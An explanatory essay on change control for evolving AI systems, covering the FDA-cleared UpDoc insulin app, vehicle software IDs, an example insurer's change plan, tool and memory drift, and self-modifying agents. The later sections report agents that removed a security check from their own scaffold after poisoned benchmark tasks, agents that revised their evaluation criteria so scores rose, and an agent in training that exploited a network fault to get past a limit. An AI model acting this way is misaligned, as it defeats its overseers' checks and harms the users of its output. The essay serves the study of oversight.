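The UpDoc app tells adults with type 2 diabetes how to take insulin, following a clinician's treatment plan. FDA (2025) cleared the app and its change control plan together on 23 December. The company describes it as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a locked algorithm calculates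 the dose.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five categories of permitted change for UpDoc, although it refers to six. UpDoc may adjust default values, add new insulin products, add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, redesign the interface, and accept data from new sources. The updated software must pass every automated test. Imported data must exactly match values entered by hand, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

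A 100% pass mark is realistic for a calculator, because testers know the right answers, but it would be much harder to apply to the part that turns a patient's spoken remark into a blood glucose reading. The summary does not mention language models or list a new model or prompt among the changes. Before replacing the model, UpDoc would therefore have to assess separately whether the change could significantly affect safety. The plan also lets the company update one of the app's own safety limits, the maximum insulin dose that clinicians can configure, and the public summary gives no ceiling for it.

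FDA has not settled how to treat changes to a model that another company supplies. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not set policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the options for handling changes, which range from internal records to authorisation before each change and include change control plans for changes the manufacturer anticipates. FDA also asks whether model developers could give it confidential information for device manufacturers to refer to in their applications. This would help most if developers also reported their updates.

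Performance can also drift even when nobody has made a distinct change, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. A change control plan would not catch this unless it also required regular checks. FDA's paper suggests repeating benchmarks periodically and having clinicians review samples of the device's output.

### Identification numbers for vehicle software

Carmakers now add functions to cars already on the road through software updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs these updates. Zastrow (2021) explains in slides for the carmaker Stellantis that the regulation is meant to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle design meets the rules.

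The UN regulation has two levels, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*, and a manufacturer must pass each separately. The first is an audit of the company's system for managing updates. At the second, which covers the vehicle type, the manufacturer must be able to prove which software version is running and whether an update affects the approval. FDA's plans authorise particular changes in advance, whereas under the UN regulation the manufacturer must show that it can recognise which changes need to go back to the authority.

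To keep track, manufacturers use a Regulation X Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where "X" stands for a particular UN regulation, such as No. 79 on steering. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains that the number identifies the software relevant to approval under that regulation, and that an inspector can read it from the vehicle. An update to the car's music player would not normally change the steering number.

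AI products could use a similar pair of numbers. A coding agent released almost daily could have an ordinary version number for each release and a second number for the assessed configuration. The second would change only when the developer altered something the safety conclusion depended on. Customers could then ignore most releases and review only the few that changed the second number.

The developer would first have to decide which parts the number covers, and leaving out a relevant part would make the number falsely reassuring. If Anthropic had left out the system prompt, for example, the number would not have changed when the company added the instruction that made Claude Code worse. UL's *Software Update Management System (SUMS)* lists processes a carmaker needs, including choosing the relevant software and checking how parts depend on each other. Parts from suppliers are a further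 difficulty, and in May 2026 regulators were still discussing how to apply the numbers to separately approved components, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A change plan for a document assistant

An insurance company could write a plan of this kind for an assistant that answers employees' questions from an index of approved documents. In this invented example, the assistant can search and read the documents but can't change anything, and it can spend up to £200 a day on model calls.

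| Change | Approval | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| New wording in the system prompt | In advance | Accuracy on 440 test questions is no more than 3 points below the original version, and every test of confidentiality passes |
| New documents in the index | In advance | They belong to an approved category, their owner has checked them, and the assistant passes the same tests |
| Write access | Fresh approval | The assistant could alter or delete records |
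| A new type of data, such as medical claims | Fresh approval | The existing tests do not cover medical privacy |
| A higher spending limit | Fresh approval | The assistant could make more attempts than the tests allowed, and a fault could cost more |

If the old and new prompts are equally accurate but give different results on 5% of questions, the company needs about 440 questions by the formula for paired tests. With that many, it has an 80% chance of showing that a harmless rewrite has not lowered accuracy by more than three points.

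The plan should also limit the number of attempts or require stronger results after each failure. A prompt that really is three points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If an employee tries 20 such prompts on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If employees reuse the same questions instead, they may gradually fit the prompt to the test.

The tests after each addition to the index are needed even though someone has checked the documents. In Bloomberg's experiments on retrieval, most models gave unsafe answers more often after reading ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs. A register of dependencies could help the company choose which other tests to repeat.

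### Why permissions are easier to limit than wording

The company can define the assistant's permissions as a set P, in which each entry pairs an action with the data it may affect. If P_max is the approved maximum, a new set P′ is acceptable when:

P′ ⊆ P_max

Ordinary software can make this comparison before a change takes effect and check every tool call against the same list. Removing a permission may make the assistant less useful, but it gives it no new access. Spending limits are even simpler to check, because the software only has to compare two numbers, such as £150 and £200.

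Prompts have no comparable order, and researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between them. Counting changed words would treat the deletion of "not" from "do not share claims data with brokers" as a small change, although it reverses the instruction. Another method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists, but opposite instructions about the same subject can have similar numbers, and the result depends on the model that produced them.

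A better measure would compare what the model does under each prompt. For prompts q and q′, it could be:

D(q, q′) = max over x of TV(π(· | q, x), π(· | q′, x))

Here x is the rest of the model's input, and π is the probability of each response. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two prompts in the probability of any set of responses. If D is zero, the prompts always produce the same behaviour.

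Nobody can calculate D, because that would require checking every possible input. A test with 440 questions gives information about those questions and similar ones, but the largest difference might occur on a rare request. D can also be close to its maximum of 1 when the differences are harmless, such as when one prompt leads the model to write "Yes" and the other "Yes, it is". A company would have to measure differences in harm instead, which would first require defining the harms and finding inputs that might cause them.

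Permission limits can also be badly designed. A limit of £20 per request, with no daily total, would let an agent spend £20,000 over 1,000 requests. Permission to read a folder covers every file added to it later. Permissions are easier to limit only if each one is narrow enough to check, which rules out a general-purpose terminal.

### Tools and memories that change during use

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The server can also send a notice that the list has changed, so an agent may gain a tool mid-task without the deployer releasing an update.

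The software usually puts tool descriptions in the model's context, so a supplier that rewrites a description changes part of what the model reads, much like editing the system prompt. The deployer can save a digital fingerprint of each approved description and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. This stops unreviewed wording, but the supplier can still change the tool's code without changing the description. The protocol also lets suppliers label a tool as read-only, but the label is only as reliable as the supplier.

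An advance plan could allow new tools only from approved servers, and only with credentials that can't write data or spend money. If a supposedly read-only tool tried to delete a file, the company's access controls would block it. They would not stop the tool's supplier from recording the agent's queries, so the plan also has to limit what the agent sends.

Stored memory changes even more often. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which accumulated experience weakened an AI system's safety, and other work in which stored skills made a system worse at its tasks. Corrupted memories can also redirect what an agent does later.

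A company can approve some kinds of memory in advance. The insurer might let its assistant store a preferred language and answer length, each chosen from a fixed list, because testers can try every combination. If the assistant can write free-form notes to itself, each note is a small change to its instructions, and the insurer could not test every note in advance. It could test the assistant with realistic sets of notes, delete old notes after a fixed time, and keep copies so that it can restore an earlier state.

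### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on self-modifying agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues used test results instead.

The system began with one simple coding agent that had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studied records of its test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. The agents developed better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a process for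 reviewing their own work.

The underlying models' weights stayed fixed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the multi-language benchmark Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewriting the agents. Both gains were larger than those in versions of the experiment without self-improvement or without the archive. Choosing the best of many agents with the same benchmark that measured the improvement probably exaggerates it somewhat, but the new features also helped with other models and tasks.

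A capability assessment of the first agent would have been badly out of date by the end, and no retraining took place that would have triggered a new one. The procedure resembled change control in some ways, since the system recorded and tested every accepted version. But the tests measured only coding ability, so an agent that deleted one of its own safety checks could have joined the archive if it still coded well. Zhang and colleagues relied on sandboxing and human supervision for safety, and the agents could not edit the procedure that chose which of them to develop further.

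Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a software problem. A company that reviewed only released versions would miss these changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

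Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave Hyperagents misleading benchmark tasks. These led the system to add an instruction to its scaffold to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after the researchers had continued the process on a clean benchmark.

When an agent can revise its own evaluation criteria, its score may rise only because the test has become easier. Pu and colleagues conclude that a change to the improvement procedure calls for reassessing the tests and safeguards for later updates. They also find that studies of reusable improvement procedures have focused more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints and human control survive.

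### Freeze the parts, approve the process or limit the effects

Companies can respond to these changes in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

| Response | Evidence needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the parts | Tests of the frozen configuration, and audits showing that it is still the one in use | Outside suppliers may change their parts, and known faults stay in place |
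| Approve the process that changes them | Evidence that the process rejects harmful changes, including faults that testers plant deliberately | The tests may not measure the relevant harm, and missed faults can accumulate |
| Enforce outer limits | Determined attempts to break the limits, and evidence that the agent cannot alter them | The agent can still cause harm within the limits |

Freezing gives the clearest evidence because the tested system and the deployed system are the same. The insurer can freeze its prompt, index and tool list, but it can freeze the model only if the provider guarantees access to a fixed version. It also has to turn off free-form memory. Even then, employees may start asking new kinds of question, and old test results are weak evidence of how the system will handle them.

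To approve a process, a company has to show that acceptable configurations lead only to other acceptable ones. Let A be the set of acceptable configurations, and U the procedure that turns a configuration c and new experience e into the next configuration. The condition is:

U(c, e) ∈ A for every c in A and every possible e

If this holds and the first configuration is acceptable, every later one is too. A manufacturer can prove something like this for a device with a few bounded settings. For a self-modifying agent, tests can only make failure less likely. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one fault after 80 updates is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Regular comparison with the original version can catch some of these faults. The task is harder if the agent can rewrite U, because the condition must then also hold for every new procedure.

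A company that relies on outer limits needs less evidence about what happens inside them. If the insurer's database blocks all writes from the assistant, a new prompt or memory does not change that. But a more capable agent may find a way around a limit that stopped earlier versions, as OpenAI's agent in training did in September 2026 when it exploited a fault in its network settings. The company should therefore try again to break the limits when the agent becomes more capable. Even a read-only assistant can misread a policy, which might lead an employee to reject a valid claim.

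UpDoc uses all three methods: a locked dosing algorithm, a process for approved changes and a maximum dose. Some errors could still get past all of them. If the language model recorded a spoken glucose reading of 120 as 220, the algorithm could correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number, and that dose could be below the maximum. Preventing this would take a separate safeguard, such as asking the patient to confirm the reading on the screen before the app calculates the dose.
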